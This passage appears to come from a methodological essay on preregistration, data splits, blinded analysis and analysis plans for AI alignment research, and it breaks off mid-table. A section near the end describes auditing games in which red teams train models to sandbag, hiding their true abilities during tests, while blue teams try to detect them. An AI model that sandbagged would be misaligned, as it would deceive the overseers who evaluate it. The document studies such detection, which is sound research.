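Ruan and colleagues published these formulas in May 2024 as a preregistration and promised to check them after four months. By September they had gathered 20 new models from eight families. The formulas predicted the new models' accuracy well on the tasks where earlier researchers had expected unpredictable jumps. Ruan and colleagues call one prediction, for arithmetic word problems without step-by-step reasoning, "a bit off", but it was still better than a prediction from training compute alone.

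A formula with all its numbers filled in leaves much less room for choice than a verbal hypothesis. Nobody could change the coefficients after seeing Llama 3.1. But the researchers didn't register how large an error would count as failure, so they had to decide afterwards what "a bit off" meant.

Zhang and colleagues used a weaker version of this design. They sorted leaderboard results by date, fitted curves to the earlier models and tested them on later ones, but they could have seen the later scores before they chose their method. Each curve estimates the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute stay below. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. On the hardest mathematics problems, later models beat the curve too often because the field was improving. A prediction can therefore fail because conditions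 have changed, even if it was right about the models it was based on.

Alignment researchers could register predictions in the same way. The team that had already seen 20 models' scores for truthfulness and sycophancy could register the direction they expect the correlation to have, then test it on new models as they are released. They would need about 29 new models to detect a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power. If models came out as fast as the four companies released those in Thomas and colleagues' study, collecting 29 would take well over a year. Public collections of fine-tuned models grow much faster, but many of these models share a parent and resemble each other, so 29 of them provide less information than 29 unrelated models.

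### Setting items aside

A researcher who doesn't want to change the model can split the test items instead. She explores one part freely, registers her hypotheses, and then tests them on the part she hasn't examined. Baldwin and colleagues recommend exploring a moderate share of the data, such as 35%, and having someone independent make the split.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this in the study of nine evaluations mentioned above. They asked whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. They compared each model's predictions about itself with its answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The sycophancy evaluation drew its questions from 57 academic subjects. The researchers used 34 to develop their methods and kept 23 for the final test.

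Before scoring any predictions on the test items, they wrote down every headline claim with a direction and, in most cases, a numerical limit. They derived the limits from the development results by fixed rules, such as adding 0.10 to a correlation to get the highest value they would accept. They also drafted the wording they would use if a claim failed. Then they ran the test once. Nine of the 13 outcomes came out as specified, one partly did, and three did not.

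The results supported the main claim that models predict their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The difference in correlation was −0.03, and the upper end of its confidence interval was +0.04, just under the registered limit of 0.05.

| Failed claim | Development items | Test items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showing the real questions to a program that writes practice scenarios makes those scenarios better predictors | Gain of 0.22 | Loss of 0.01 |
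| Models' answers fit their own behaviour best on two particular evaluations | Advantages of 0.21 and 0.17 | −0.11 and 0.03 |
| The most advanced models know themselves no better than smaller ones | Expected a gain below 0.05 | Gain of 0.02, but possibly as much as 0.17 |

The second failure came from picking the topic where a safety reminder looked best. Two of the evaluations stood out on the development items, partly by luck, and the pattern vanished on new items. Blandfort and Pawar observe that the quantities they had estimated from the fewest conditions changed the most. Without the split, they would probably have reported both patterns and given a sensible reason for each. The third claim failed because the data were too noisy to rule out a modest improvement, so they report only that they found none.

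Some of the nine successes are less impressive because their limits were generous. One claim allowed a correlation of up to 0.17, and the test gave 0.03. A count such as "nine of 13" therefore means little unless the reader knows how easily each claim could have failed.

Readers also have to trust that Blandfort and Pawar scored the test items only once. They kept the plan in their own public code repository, whose history they can rewrite, rather than with an independent registry. They disclose that in a pilot they had already run some early questions on the blackmail scenarios, which were supposed to be untouched. They say they used none of those results to choose their methods, and the 13 registered outcomes exclude the blackmail evaluation.

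Splitting the data only helps if nobody has seen the results for the held-out part. Splitting a public leaderboard at random doesn't achieve this, because the results for both halves are already public. A researcher who generates her own responses can easily ensure it by sending the held-out requests to the model only after she has registered the plan. If the responses already exist, a colleague can withhold them from her until she has registered it.

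Related items should stay in the same part of the split. If a benchmark contains five rewordings of one request and three end up in the exploratory part, the other two are hardly new. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this by holding out whole subjects. With a collection of models, researchers can hold out all the models built on the same parent. Baldwin and colleagues add that both parts still come from one sample, so a finding that holds in both should also be tested on independent data.

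### What the split costs

The researcher with 800 requests can calculate in advance how much statistical power she would lose by exploring on some of them. With all 800, her standard error was 2.83 points, so a test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 7.9 points. If she explores on 35% of the requests, 520 remain for the test, or 260 in each condition. The standard error rises to √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 260), or 3.5 points, and the difference she can detect with 80% power rises to 9.8 points. Her chance of detecting a real effect of 7.9 points falls from 80% to 62%. To get back to 80%, she would need about 1,230 requests in total.

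The split limits claims about a subgroup much more. Each of the eight topics has about 65 held-out requests, or roughly 32 in each condition. The same calculation gives a detectable difference of about 28 points, but the unsafe rate starts at only 20%, so no improvement could be that large. When she explores by topic, she has about 17 requests per condition, so the standard error is more than 13 points and most of what she sees will be noise. With 800 requests, she can use the split to choose between two wordings of the reminder, but not to find the topic where it works best.

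A language model doesn't remember its previous answers, so she can send each held-out request twice, once with the reminder and once without, which is often impossible with people. That gives 520 answers in each condition. Even if the two answers to the same request were unrelated, the detectable difference would fall to 6.9 points, smaller than the original study could detect with all 800 requests. The two answers are usually similar, since some requests are harder to refuse than others, and this improves the precision further. The split reduces power mainly when the responses are saved outputs that nobody can generate again.

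She can use the held-out part for only one round of testing. If the registered test fails and she adjusts the reminder, she needs new items. The reusable holdout allows more rounds, but needs far more data to guarantee its accuracy.

### Writing new items

New items avoid both problems of a split, since they take no data from the original study and can be as numerous as the budget allows. The best-known attempt is GSM1k, a set of 1,000 primary-school arithmetic problems that the company Scale AI commissioned to match the older public set GSM8K. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes how GSM1k's creators matched the two sets on how often people solve the problems, how many steps they take and how large the answers are. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading ones scored about the same on both sets. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems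 tended to have larger gaps between their two scores.

This association suggests that some models had memorised old problems, but the gap alone doesn't prove it. The new problems could be harder in a way that the matching missed, or the models could have learned the style of the old problems without having seen the problems themselves. *Excess Separability* proposes first checking whether superficial features can distinguish the two sets. If those features do no better than guessing, the matching probably worked. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that nobody can guarantee that GSM1k was new to every model.

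Comparing several models helps to separate these explanations. Most models should lose a similar amount if the new items are just harder, whereas the losses should depend on each model's training data if memorisation is the cause. The GSM1k gaps differed widely between model families, which suggests memorisation in at least some families.

More recent evidence is less clear. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks for agents. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve wrote them from scratch to limit contamination. Another benchmark, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that the models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks. But drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are similar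 enough that harder tasks could explain most of them. A model that predates DeepSWE would be a useful control, because it could not have trained on the tasks.

Safety tests have the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reported that a safety filter's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, though the intent of the new prompts was also better disguised.

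Language models can now write the new items cheaply. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested machine-written problems by hiding part of each one and asking a model to fill it in, which is easier if the model has memorised the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the missing part correctly much less often than they did on existing benchmarks. The models had probably not memorised the new problems, but those problems may not measure the same thing as the old ones.

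A difference in difficulty matters much less in a registered experiment than in a comparison of old and new scores. If the researcher writes 800 new dangerous requests and sends each one with and without the reminder, both conditions contain the same requests. Harder requests will raise the unsafe rate in both conditions, but the difference between the two rates will still measure the reminder's effect on these requests. She only needs to avoid requests so easy that the model always refuses, or so hard that it never does.

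If she knows how the old requests came out, however, someone who hasn't seen those results should write the new ones. A writer who remembers that the reminder did best on self-harm may write more requests about self-harm, or word them like the successful ones. An AI assistant that has read her results could do the same. The plan should also fix the number of requests per topic and the instructions for writing them.

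## Hiding the answer while the analysis is designed

A team that can't get new data may still be able to use analysis blinding, in which someone alters or relabels the existing data to hide the result from the analyst. The analyst uses this version to choose exclusions and to write and debug the code, then runs the finished analysis once on the real data. The method comes from physics. It protects much less when the analyst has already seen the result on a leaderboard.

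### From physics to psychology

In 1932, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His calculation depended on an angle in the apparatus, so he asked his machinist to make it close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and he didn't learn the exact angle until he had finished everything else. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, use this case to explain the worry that a physicist will look for errors only until the result agrees with the accepted value. Four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s were all off by about 17 km/s in the same direction. Klein and Roodman also found that, historically, measurements of four other quantities tended to fall closer to the averages published before them than to the modern values. They admit that shared techniques with the same undiscovered flaw could also explain this pattern.

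Very small biases can create a false signal. In one of their examples, an analysis starts with 2,500 events and applies ten selection rules in turn, each of which should keep 90% of the events that reach it. If the physicist tunes the rules so that each keeps 1% more events than it should in the region of interest, the surplus looks like a signal of about three standard errors.

The KTeV experiment, which measured a tiny asymmetry in how particles called kaons decay, had its software hide the answer. Instead of the true value, the program printed

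hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + *C*,

where the program picked both the sign and the constant *C* at random. *C* typically had a size of around 60 × 10⁻⁴, while the experiment aimed for a precision of 1 to 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the printed number said almost nothing about the true one. The team removed the sign earlier, because it needed to study its measurement errors, but revealed the full result only a week before making it public.

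MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, urged other sciences to blind their analyses too. In the passages that Christensen quotes from their *Nature* article, one investigator or a computer program perturbs the values or the labels, and everyone else works on the perturbed data. Before unblinding, the team should agree to publish whatever comes out, and it should label any later analysis "post-blind". MacCoun and Perlmutter prefer blinding to preregistration because nobody can anticipate every decision and programming bug. Dutilh, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers proposed blinding for experimental psychology in *Flexible Yet Fair* (2021). They argue that preregistration does not distinguish fishing for significance from adapting sensibly to odd data, while a blinded analyst can adapt without knowing which way the change will move the result.

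### Four ways to hide a result

Suppose six responses have harm scores from 0 to 10, and three of them come from a model that received the safety reminder. The table shows what an analyst would see under different kinds of blinding.

| Words in response | Condition | Masked name | True score | Shuffled score | Score with offset | Decoy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 210 | Reminder | K | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
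| 340 | Reminder | K | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 15 | Reminder | K | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 280 | None | M | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 190 | None | M | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 260 | None | M | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| **Reminder minus none** | | **K minus M: −3** | **−3** | **−0.3** | **+1** | **+3** |

**Shuffling the outcome** means randomly reassigning the scores to responses. *Flexible Yet Fair*, the authors' synopsis on Bayesian Spectacles, recommends it for studies that relate several predictors to one outcome, because it preserves the relations among the predictors. The analyst can still see the spread of the scores, how many are missing, and that one response stops after 15 words. But she can't see that the judge gave this cut-off response the lowest harm score, possibly by mistake.

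How to shuffle depends on the study's design. In *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) shuffled across people when each person saw one condition, and within each person when everyone saw all conditions. They kept each person's answers to related questions together so that the analyst could check whether those answers agreed. For saved outputs, if the model answered each request both with and without the reminder, this would mean shuffling the two scores within each request. Several judges' scores of the same response would stay together. Baldwin and colleagues warn that shuffling every column separately goes too far, because the analyst can no longer see which predictors overlap or what predicts missing data.

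**Masking the condition names** keeps an analyst from favouring one side, but she can still search for a difference. Under the ARRIVE guidelines' *Essential 10*, a standard for reporting animal research, the analyst should know which data belong together but not which treatment each group received. She therefore sees the true gap and its p-value, but not its direction. In the earlier example, if the reminder is useless, an analyst who picks the smallest p-value from the 24 independent specifications will still get a significant result 71% of the time. She will get one in the reminder's favour about 35% of the time, compared with 46% for someone who can see the names.

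**Adding a hidden offset** has a similar weakness. In the table, the offset adds 4 to every score with the reminder, so a fall of 3 looks like a rise of 1. But the offset is the same whichever exclusion rule she uses, so if one rule lowers the estimate by a further half point, she will see that change. An offset hides the accepted value from a physicist who is tempted to aim for it, but a researcher who wants the largest possible fall can still rank all her specifications. KTeV's random sign helps by hiding which end of the ranking has the largest fall. An offset also doesn't suit labels like "safe" and "unsafe", or scores near the end of a scale, where a harm score of 12 out of 10 would reveal it. In those cases the program should alter only the final estimate, as KTeV did.

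**Decoy datasets** are false versions of the data that the analyst can't tell from the real one. She might get four files, one real and three decoys, and have to write one analysis that handles all of them. If she tunes it to the file with the nicest result, she has a one in four chance of having tuned it to the real data, so the average bias in the earlier example would fall from 5.5 points to about 1.4. The decoys need planted effects of various sizes, because a strong real effect would stand out among plain shuffles. According to Edge's *Blind Analysis*, fake signals were sometimes added to the data at LIGO, and the physicists looking for gravitational waves there took the analysis as far as preparing a publication before learning whether a signal was real.

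| Technique | What it hides | What the analyst can still check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled outcome | Any link between the scores and the other columns | Spread of scores, missing data, balance between conditions |
| Masked names | Which condition is which | Everything else, including the size of the gap |
| Hidden offset | The size of the effect, and its direction if the sign is random | Individual responses, and how far each choice moves the estimate |
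| Decoys | Which file is real | Everything, but some of the oddities she finds will be artificial |

For most reanalyses of saved outputs, shuffling is the best default because it is the only one of these methods that hides how each specification affects the result, but it can hide too much. In Symmetry's *the facts and nothing but the facts*, scientists on LUX, a dark matter search, reported that concealing part of the data causes trouble when that part contains rare events they need to see. An alignment team has the same problem if a few bizarre transcripts would reveal that the test environment was broken. In that case, someone other than the analyst should read the transcripts.

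### What 120 teams showed

The best comparison of analysis blinding with preregistration is *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023). In that project, 120 teams analysed the same data to test whether religious people report higher well-being, and whether this depends on how normal religion is in their country. Sixty-one teams preregistered an analysis, and 59 developed theirs on a blinded version of the data.

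The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and on fewer points when they did. The Bayes factor for this was 71.40, which means the data were about 71 times as probable if blinding reduces deviations as under the competing hypothesis. The researchers had also expected blinding to save time, but a Bayes factor of 13.19 favoured the hypothesis that both methods take about equally long. They found moderate evidence on whether blinding was less frustrating and none on whether it took less effort.

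An earlier summary by the researchers, Bayesian Spectacles' *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*, put the probability of deviating from the analysis plan at 38% for preregistering teams and 20% for blinded ones. The biggest differences were in exclusions, where 10 of the 11 teams that deviated had preregistered, and in how teams measured religiosity, where 8 of 9 had. This makes sense, since a team that has seen the real spread of answers and gaps in the data will meet fewer surprises later.

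The experiment could not measure whether blinded teams reached more accurate conclusions, because nobody knows the true relation between religiosity and well-being. On the first question, all but three teams found a positive relation, which left little room for either method to change the conclusion. The data were also new, so the experiment can't show whether blinding helps a team that already knows its results, which is the usual situation in alignment research.

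MacCoun and Perlmutter wanted researchers to test how well blinding works, and alignment researchers could do this more easily than most. They could split a model's responses into two arbitrary groups, tell 60 teams that the model had received a reminder before writing one of the groups, and count how many teams find an effect with and without blinding.

### A procedure for saved outputs

The procedure needs at least two people: a key holder, who knows which model and condition produced each response, and an analyst, who doesn't. The key holder should have no stake in the result and should not help choose the analysis.

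1. The key holder replaces the model and condition names with random codes, and removes file names, dates, costs and anything else that differs between conditions for technical reasons.
2. She removes telltale phrases from the responses by a written rule and keeps the originals.
3. Raters or LLM judges score the cleaned responses and send the scores only to her.
4. She shuffles the scores and gives the analyst the shuffled file.
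5. The analyst writes and debugs the whole analysis, and the team registers it along with a promise to report the result.
6. The key holder releases the true scores and the key, and the analyst runs the registered script once.
7. The team labels every later change as post-blind.

PCI Registered Reports lists a blinded analyst among the extra protections for heavily exposed studies. Authors who use one may submit a general plan instead of an exact one, provided that they describe the blinded procedure in enough detail to reproduce it and the blinding is robust.

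A key holder could have a program release the key only if the analysis script's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, matches the one on OSF. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), a study of whether image and language models represent things alike, used a similar check. Its plan was a file with the hypotheses, tests, tolerances and list of models, and the author recorded the file's hash. The program for the full study runs only if the plan is frozen and the hash matches. The plan stayed on the author's own machine rather than in a public registry, so the paper calls it "locked in advance" and avoids the word preregistration.

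In a team of one or two people, it may be enough to store the model's outputs without scoring them. The medical study *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) saved one prediction per patient and prompting method, and computed nothing that involved the patients' true outcomes until the analysis plan was frozen. The paper acknowledges that the researchers already knew the development results for all 11 cancers when they froze the plan, and that they finished running a larger model after seeing how the smaller one did. They kept the larger model's scores blinded until those runs were complete, then analysed them once with the frozen code.

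Klein and Roodman suggest that a wider group should approve the unblinding, so that the analysts can't decide alone when they are ready. If a blind analysis contains a mistake, they would let the team correct it before publishing, as long as the team discloses which changes came after the unblinding. In a psychology study, *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, for example, the analyst changed the registered plan slightly while still blind, to fix an inconsistency. After unblinding, a typo turned up in the code for two of the hypotheses, and correcting it seemed harmless because there was only one way to do so. A less obvious bug would be more troubling, because people look harder for mistakes in results they dislike.

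The log should therefore record every file the key holder handed over and when, the random seed for the shuffle, the number of phrases she removed in each condition, each version of the script, and who opened the key. If the analyst uses an AI agent, the agent should work in a folder that doesn't contain the key or the original outputs, and the log should include its session log.

### Keeping raters and judges from knowing the condition

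Raters can bias the results if they can tell which response is supposed to be safer, and blinding the analyst doesn't prevent this. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) had clinicians score transcripts from two AI systems. The clinicians weren't told the hypothesis, which models were used, which condition each transcript came from, or that the transcripts were paired. The researchers labeled the transcripts only with random codes and removed formatting markers, turn counts and information about response length. No clinician scored both transcripts in a pair.

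*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also hid the models' names from its raters, but each rater had already collected the 620 responses they rated, by putting 62 questions to each of ten models. This weakened the blinding, because raters may well have recognised the models' styles or remembered particular answers. Someone else should have collected the responses.

An LLM judge should also be blind to the condition. Its prompt should leave out the hypothesis and the model's name, and the transcript should leave out the system prompt, since the safety reminder would reveal the condition. The judge should assess each response in a fresh session, with the responses in random order. If it compares pairs, the order within each pair should be random too.

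Phrasing that reveals the model or the condition is harder to remove. A response may name the company that made the model, or start with "As the instructions remind me". The key holder can delete such phrases by applying the same rule in both conditions. But if the reminder makes the model add warnings, those warnings are part of its effect, and deleting them would change what the study measures. Having another model rewrite every response would remove more of the style, but it might also make a harmful answer vaguer and therefore safer.

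The key holder can test the blinding by asking a separate model to guess the condition behind each response. With 200 responses, half from each condition, random guessing would rarely get more than 114 right. If the model gets 130, the responses contain clues to the condition. Those clues might simply be the effect itself, because a safer response is more likely to have come from the condition with the reminder. Comparing guesses only among responses with the same harm score helps separate the effect from other clues.

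None of this corrects a judge that mistakes warnings for safety.

### How a mask fails

Hiding model names most often fails because the analyst already knows the ranking. Suppose a leaderboard lists five models with unsafe rates of 4%, 9%, 15%, 22% and 31%, and the team gets the same saved responses with the models renamed A to E. Anyone who calculates the five rates can work out the names in a minute. With only two conditions and a known winner, the averages immediately show which is which. Shuffling the scores prevents this, as long as nothing else in the file identifies the models.

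When the data are public, the analyst can undo the masking by downloading the original file again and searching it for one sentence from a masked response. The match shows her which model wrote that response and every other response with the same code.

An analyst can also predict the hidden scores from information she is allowed to see. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (Fisher, 2020) analyses a deliberately biased analyst who sees the conditions and background variables but no outcomes, and who picks the analysis she predicts will look best. Under the paper's assumptions, her average estimate is at least ρ times as large as that of an analyst who sees everything, where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes.

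For the team that wanted to score old responses with a new judge, the old labels predict the new ones very well. If the new judge reverses 10% of the old labels at random, ρ is about 0.69, so hiding the new labels would remove at most 31% of the bias when the reported difference is pure noise. If the judge reverses 30%, ρ falls to about 0.30, and blinding could remove up to 70%. These figures describe what is possible under blinding rather than what usually happens, since most researchers aren't trying to cheat.

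Blinding only protects choices that depend on something the researcher hasn't yet learned, such as the labels from a judge that nobody has run. If she remembers that the reminder worked under a keyword judge and failed under an LLM judge, she can still write the keyword judge into her script, even if the data is perfectly shuffled.

### An analyst who has never looked

An outside analyst may therefore protect a study better than blinding the team does. If the team remembers which of the 24 specifications looked best and registers that one, the expected bias is still 5.5 points, however carefully the team shuffled the file. An analyst who knows none of the results can't choose on that basis, so her expected bias is zero. She should also work on shuffled data, because otherwise she would soon learn the results too.

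The outsider who designs the analysis should fill in an exposure statement, because a specialist in the field has probably seen the same leaderboard. She will also need to ask the researchers questions, and their answers can reveal the results. "We'd normally leave out the refusals" may be honest advice, or the researchers may say it because leaving them out made the effect appear. Putting all questions and answers in writing lets readers judge whether the results leaked. A language model can replace the outsider only if it can't have been exposed to the results.

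An outsider's analysis can't correct the bias introduced when the team chooses a question because of the data. If the team asks her about self-harm requests because the gap looked largest there, her analysis will confirm a gap that was partly luck, so testing that claim requires new requests.

### Blinded audits of AI models

The clearest examples of blinding in alignment research are audits, in which people try to find out whether something is wrong with a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit run as a contest. A red team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning that they hid their true abilities during a test. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which ones.

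The blue team didn't know which of the five models were sandbagging or how the red team had trained them. It was not allowed to work out which public models the five came from, and had to disclose anything it came across about this. A referee enforced the rules, and a trial game was run beforehand to check whether information could leak between the teams. In the first phase, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It learned nothing about its score before the second phase, in which it could also train the models. It classified two correctly in that phase.

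After the game, both teams looked for methods that might have worked, and several seemed promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won, since a suitable method is much easier to find once you know the answer. Many papers on detecting deception report only successes found with the answer known. The referee was not blinded. They had reviewed the red team's methods and also rated how convincing the blue team's evidence was.

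Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answers. *AuditBench* therefore uses an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then gave ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The people who built the tools, however, used the answers for 12 of the models, refining the tools with a measure of whether their output pointed to the true behaviour. The results for those models appear alongside the rest.

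The blinding may also fail with newer agents, because the 14 hidden behaviours have been public since early 2026 and could be in their training data. Anyone who repeats the test with a newer agent should first ask it to guess the behaviours without access to any of the models.

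## Writing the plan when the data are known

When a researcher reanalyses saved outputs, somebody else has already chosen the models, prompts and settings. She still has to decide which outputs to use, how to score them, what to compare and what would count as failure. Three published templates help with these decisions, though none fits saved outputs exactly.

### Three templates

In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg and colleagues (2021) wrote separate question lists for different kinds of language technology papers. They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration. Their list for experiments has 15 questions, covering hypotheses, variables, software, hardware, settings and data. Researchers who use an existing data set also describe how familiar they are with it and how far earlier work with it shaped their hypotheses. For a reproduction,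 they define success, failure and the margin of error beforehand, and state whether they expect to succeed.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that "the data" can mean the test items, the models' outputs or people's judgments of those outputs. They think it is typically fine to preregister when the items are public but the outputs and scores don't exist yet. This standard is too lenient for a famous benchmark, because a new model's score is often easy to guess from its predecessor's. They also suggest preregistering only one part of a study, such as the human evaluation, which suits a team whose only new data will be labels.

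*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits the plan into two phases. Before training a model, researchers register the question, the outcome, the test data, the metrics and the baselines. Before testing it, they register the finished model, any changes to their earlier answers, and whether they have ever accessed the test data. A team building a deception detector could use this format, since nobody can describe the final detector before developing it.

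The plan defines the problem first because the definition can decide the result. In an example from Hofman and colleagues, a model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts is right almost 100% of the time, mainly because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of reposts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation.

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the template to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had to be reminded to commit to one option. One wanted to register two kinds of model, and another considered two ways of filling in missing values. A third came to prefer a different method during training but kept to the registered one. Asked what they would do if test accuracy were disappointing, three of the six described going back to the test data in ways that could invalidate the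 result unless they reported every step. Jessica Hullman, in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the study, concludes that "it's still an honor system". Six students in 90-minute sessions can't show how common these problems are, but the problems arose even though the students had just heard why the plan existed.

Vaccaro's template is the closest to alignment research. Researchers who use it give exact model identifiers, token and retry limits, verbatim prompts, and the judge's version and prompt. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot runs and whether the results shaped the hypotheses. If later steps depend on a pilot, they register the rule, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%.

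### The statement nobody can sign

On Vaccaro's form, researchers attest that data collection has not begun, which a team reusing saved outputs cannot truthfully do. Deleting the attestation isn't enough, because readers still need to know what was unknown when the team wrote the plan.

Some recent studies have found better wording. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of automatic transcription, registered its plan before the scoring script ran on the full data. It specifies that the results for 17 recording sides outside the pilot, and all results from one of the two providers, "did not exist in analyzed form" at that point. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) lists the researchers' contact with the data before registration and gives the date they fixed each part of the plan.

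For saved outputs, the attestation could be replaced with something like this:

> These responses already exist, and we downloaded them on 3 October 2026. Our exposure statement lists what each author and AI tool has seen. Nobody on the team has run the registered judge on these responses or compared the two conditions. We have filed no other plan for these hypotheses and data.

The last sentence comes from the integrity statement in van den Akker and colleagues' template. A team that can't truthfully write the third sentence should call its analysis exploratory.

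### Choosing and checking the outputs

**The claim** should name the models it covers. Saved outputs from six models can support a claim about those six, but six is a small sample of language models in general. PCI Registered Reports also asks that hypotheses refer to specific variables rather than concepts. For example, a hypothesis should say "the reminder lowers the share of answers that the judge labels unsafe" rather than "the reminder makes models safer".

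**The model version** may differ from the label on the file. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses because an older Gemini model had produced them, and another 66 because the stored prompt belonged to a different question. In the transcription study, the software recorded the length of each prompt but not its text or the model version the provider had used. The plan therefore needs a rule for outputs of uncertain origin. If the team will add models that don't exist yet, the plan also needs a rule for which ones are eligible.

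The plan should state **the benchmark version and items**, with the items listed by number. Gringras registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy and later realised that they asked for facts about AI models, such as whether the model uses self-attention. He added real sycophancy questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a control. Reading a sample of the questions before registering would probably have prevented the mistake, and it reveals much less about the results than reading the answers.

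Question format matters too. When Gringras removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, measured safety rose by 4.8 points on the bias test and 19.6 points on the sycophancy test. The highest-scoring model on the sycophancy test also changed, from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6. An LLM judge scored the open answers while a program scored the multiple-choice ones, so the scoring method may explain part of the difference.

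**Prompts and settings** belong in the plan word for word, because researchers are bad at guessing which details are harmless. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that handle images and text, lists its written predictions that failed. One was that rewording an instruction would change a score by at most 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but one small model's score ranged from 0.800 to 0.859. Another was that two graphics chips would give nearly the same score in at least 95% of cases, but they did so in around 40%.

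### Scoring them

The plan should specify the judge model's version, prompt and settings, and how to handle failed calls. A company can change a model without changing its name, so the team should have the judge score a fixed set of responses again later and compare the labels. When Gringras did this with 10,870 labels, 98.3% stayed the same.

The plan needs separate rules for refusals, empty answers and unparsable answers. Refusing is the right response only when the request is dangerous. Gringras excluded 625 empty responses, most of which had hit the length limit, but kept unparsable multiple-choice answers and counted them as wrong.

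Excluding answers is risky when the experimental condition can cause the exclusions. If a safety reminder makes answers longer, more of them will be cut off at the length limit. Dropping those answers makes the two groups no longer comparable, even though the researcher assigned the reminder at random. The plan can avoid this by keeping every answer and specifying how to label the incomplete ones, though the label may be wrong for some of them.

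**The primary measure** should be a single number. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) registered one threshold for its main result and limited the other five values in its grid to sensitivity checks. This kept the researchers from making whichever threshold looked best the main result, even though they had labelled the analysis exploratory.

### Deciding what each result will mean

Specifying **the smallest effect that matters** keeps a trivial difference from counting as a success. In van den Akker and colleagues' worked example, a result supports the hypothesis only if p is below 0.01 and the effect exceeds a stated minimum. They admit choosing that minimum by intuition. Relying on intuition is riskier with known data, because a researcher who remembers a fall of four points can set the minimum at three. She should justify the minimum by something outside the data, such as how many needless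 refusals the reminder causes.

**The test** should be able to show that an effect is negligible as well as that it exists. Gringras registered a margin of two points either way and used two one-sided tests, one to rule out a larger fall and one to rule out a larger rise. One of his agent set-ups, ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, lowered measured safety by 0.8 points. This was statistically significant (p = 0.017) but within the margin. Without the registered margin, he could have defended reporting either that ReAct harms safety or that it makes no practical difference.

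**How to read each result** is the field that researchers most often leave out, and PCI Registered Reports requires it for studies that test hypotheses. For each hypothesis, authors state which outcomes would confirm or disconfirm it and which theory could turn out to be wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* fixed one such rule as a formula before any of its compressed models existed. Van den Akker and colleagues cite a finding that researchers call almost 40% of p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 "marginally significant". Registering beforehand what such a value will mean makes this harder to do.

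The plan should also cover the case where the test can't answer the question, for example because the model almost never gives unsafe answers even without the reminder. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* registered "premise not met" as a separate possible result. PCI Registered Reports similarly encourages checks that don't depend on the hypothesis, such as confirming that the method can detect a known difference.

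When a main test fails, researchers are tempted to present a secondary result as a partial success. The plan for *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) bars presenting any secondary result as a "consolation finding". The main test failed, and the paper describes its secondary analyses only as details of a null result.

### Running every defensible specification

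Filling in all these fields doesn't help much if the team already knows which answers favour its hypothesis. When it can't get unseen evidence, it should add a blinded analyst, a multiverse analysis or a stricter threshold.

A multiverse analysis spares the researcher from picking one specification, and a specification curve displays all the results in order of size. The analysis goes as follows:

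1. List the choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as the judge or the rule for garbled answers.
2. List the defensible options for each choice.
3. Combine them, and remove combinations that make no sense.
4. Run every remaining specification on the same data.
5. Sort the estimates from smallest to largest, and mark under each one which options produced it.
6. Summarise the whole set by a rule fixed beforehand.

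In the earlier example, a judge, here called judge A, found 80 unsafe answers among the 400 with the reminder and the same number among the 400 without. There were 14 garbled answers with the reminder and 26 without. Suppose judge B, which treats warnings as a sign of safety, finds only 68 unsafe answers with the reminder and 80 without. Two judges and three rules for garbled answers make six specifications.

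| Fall in unsafe answers | Judge | Garbled answers |
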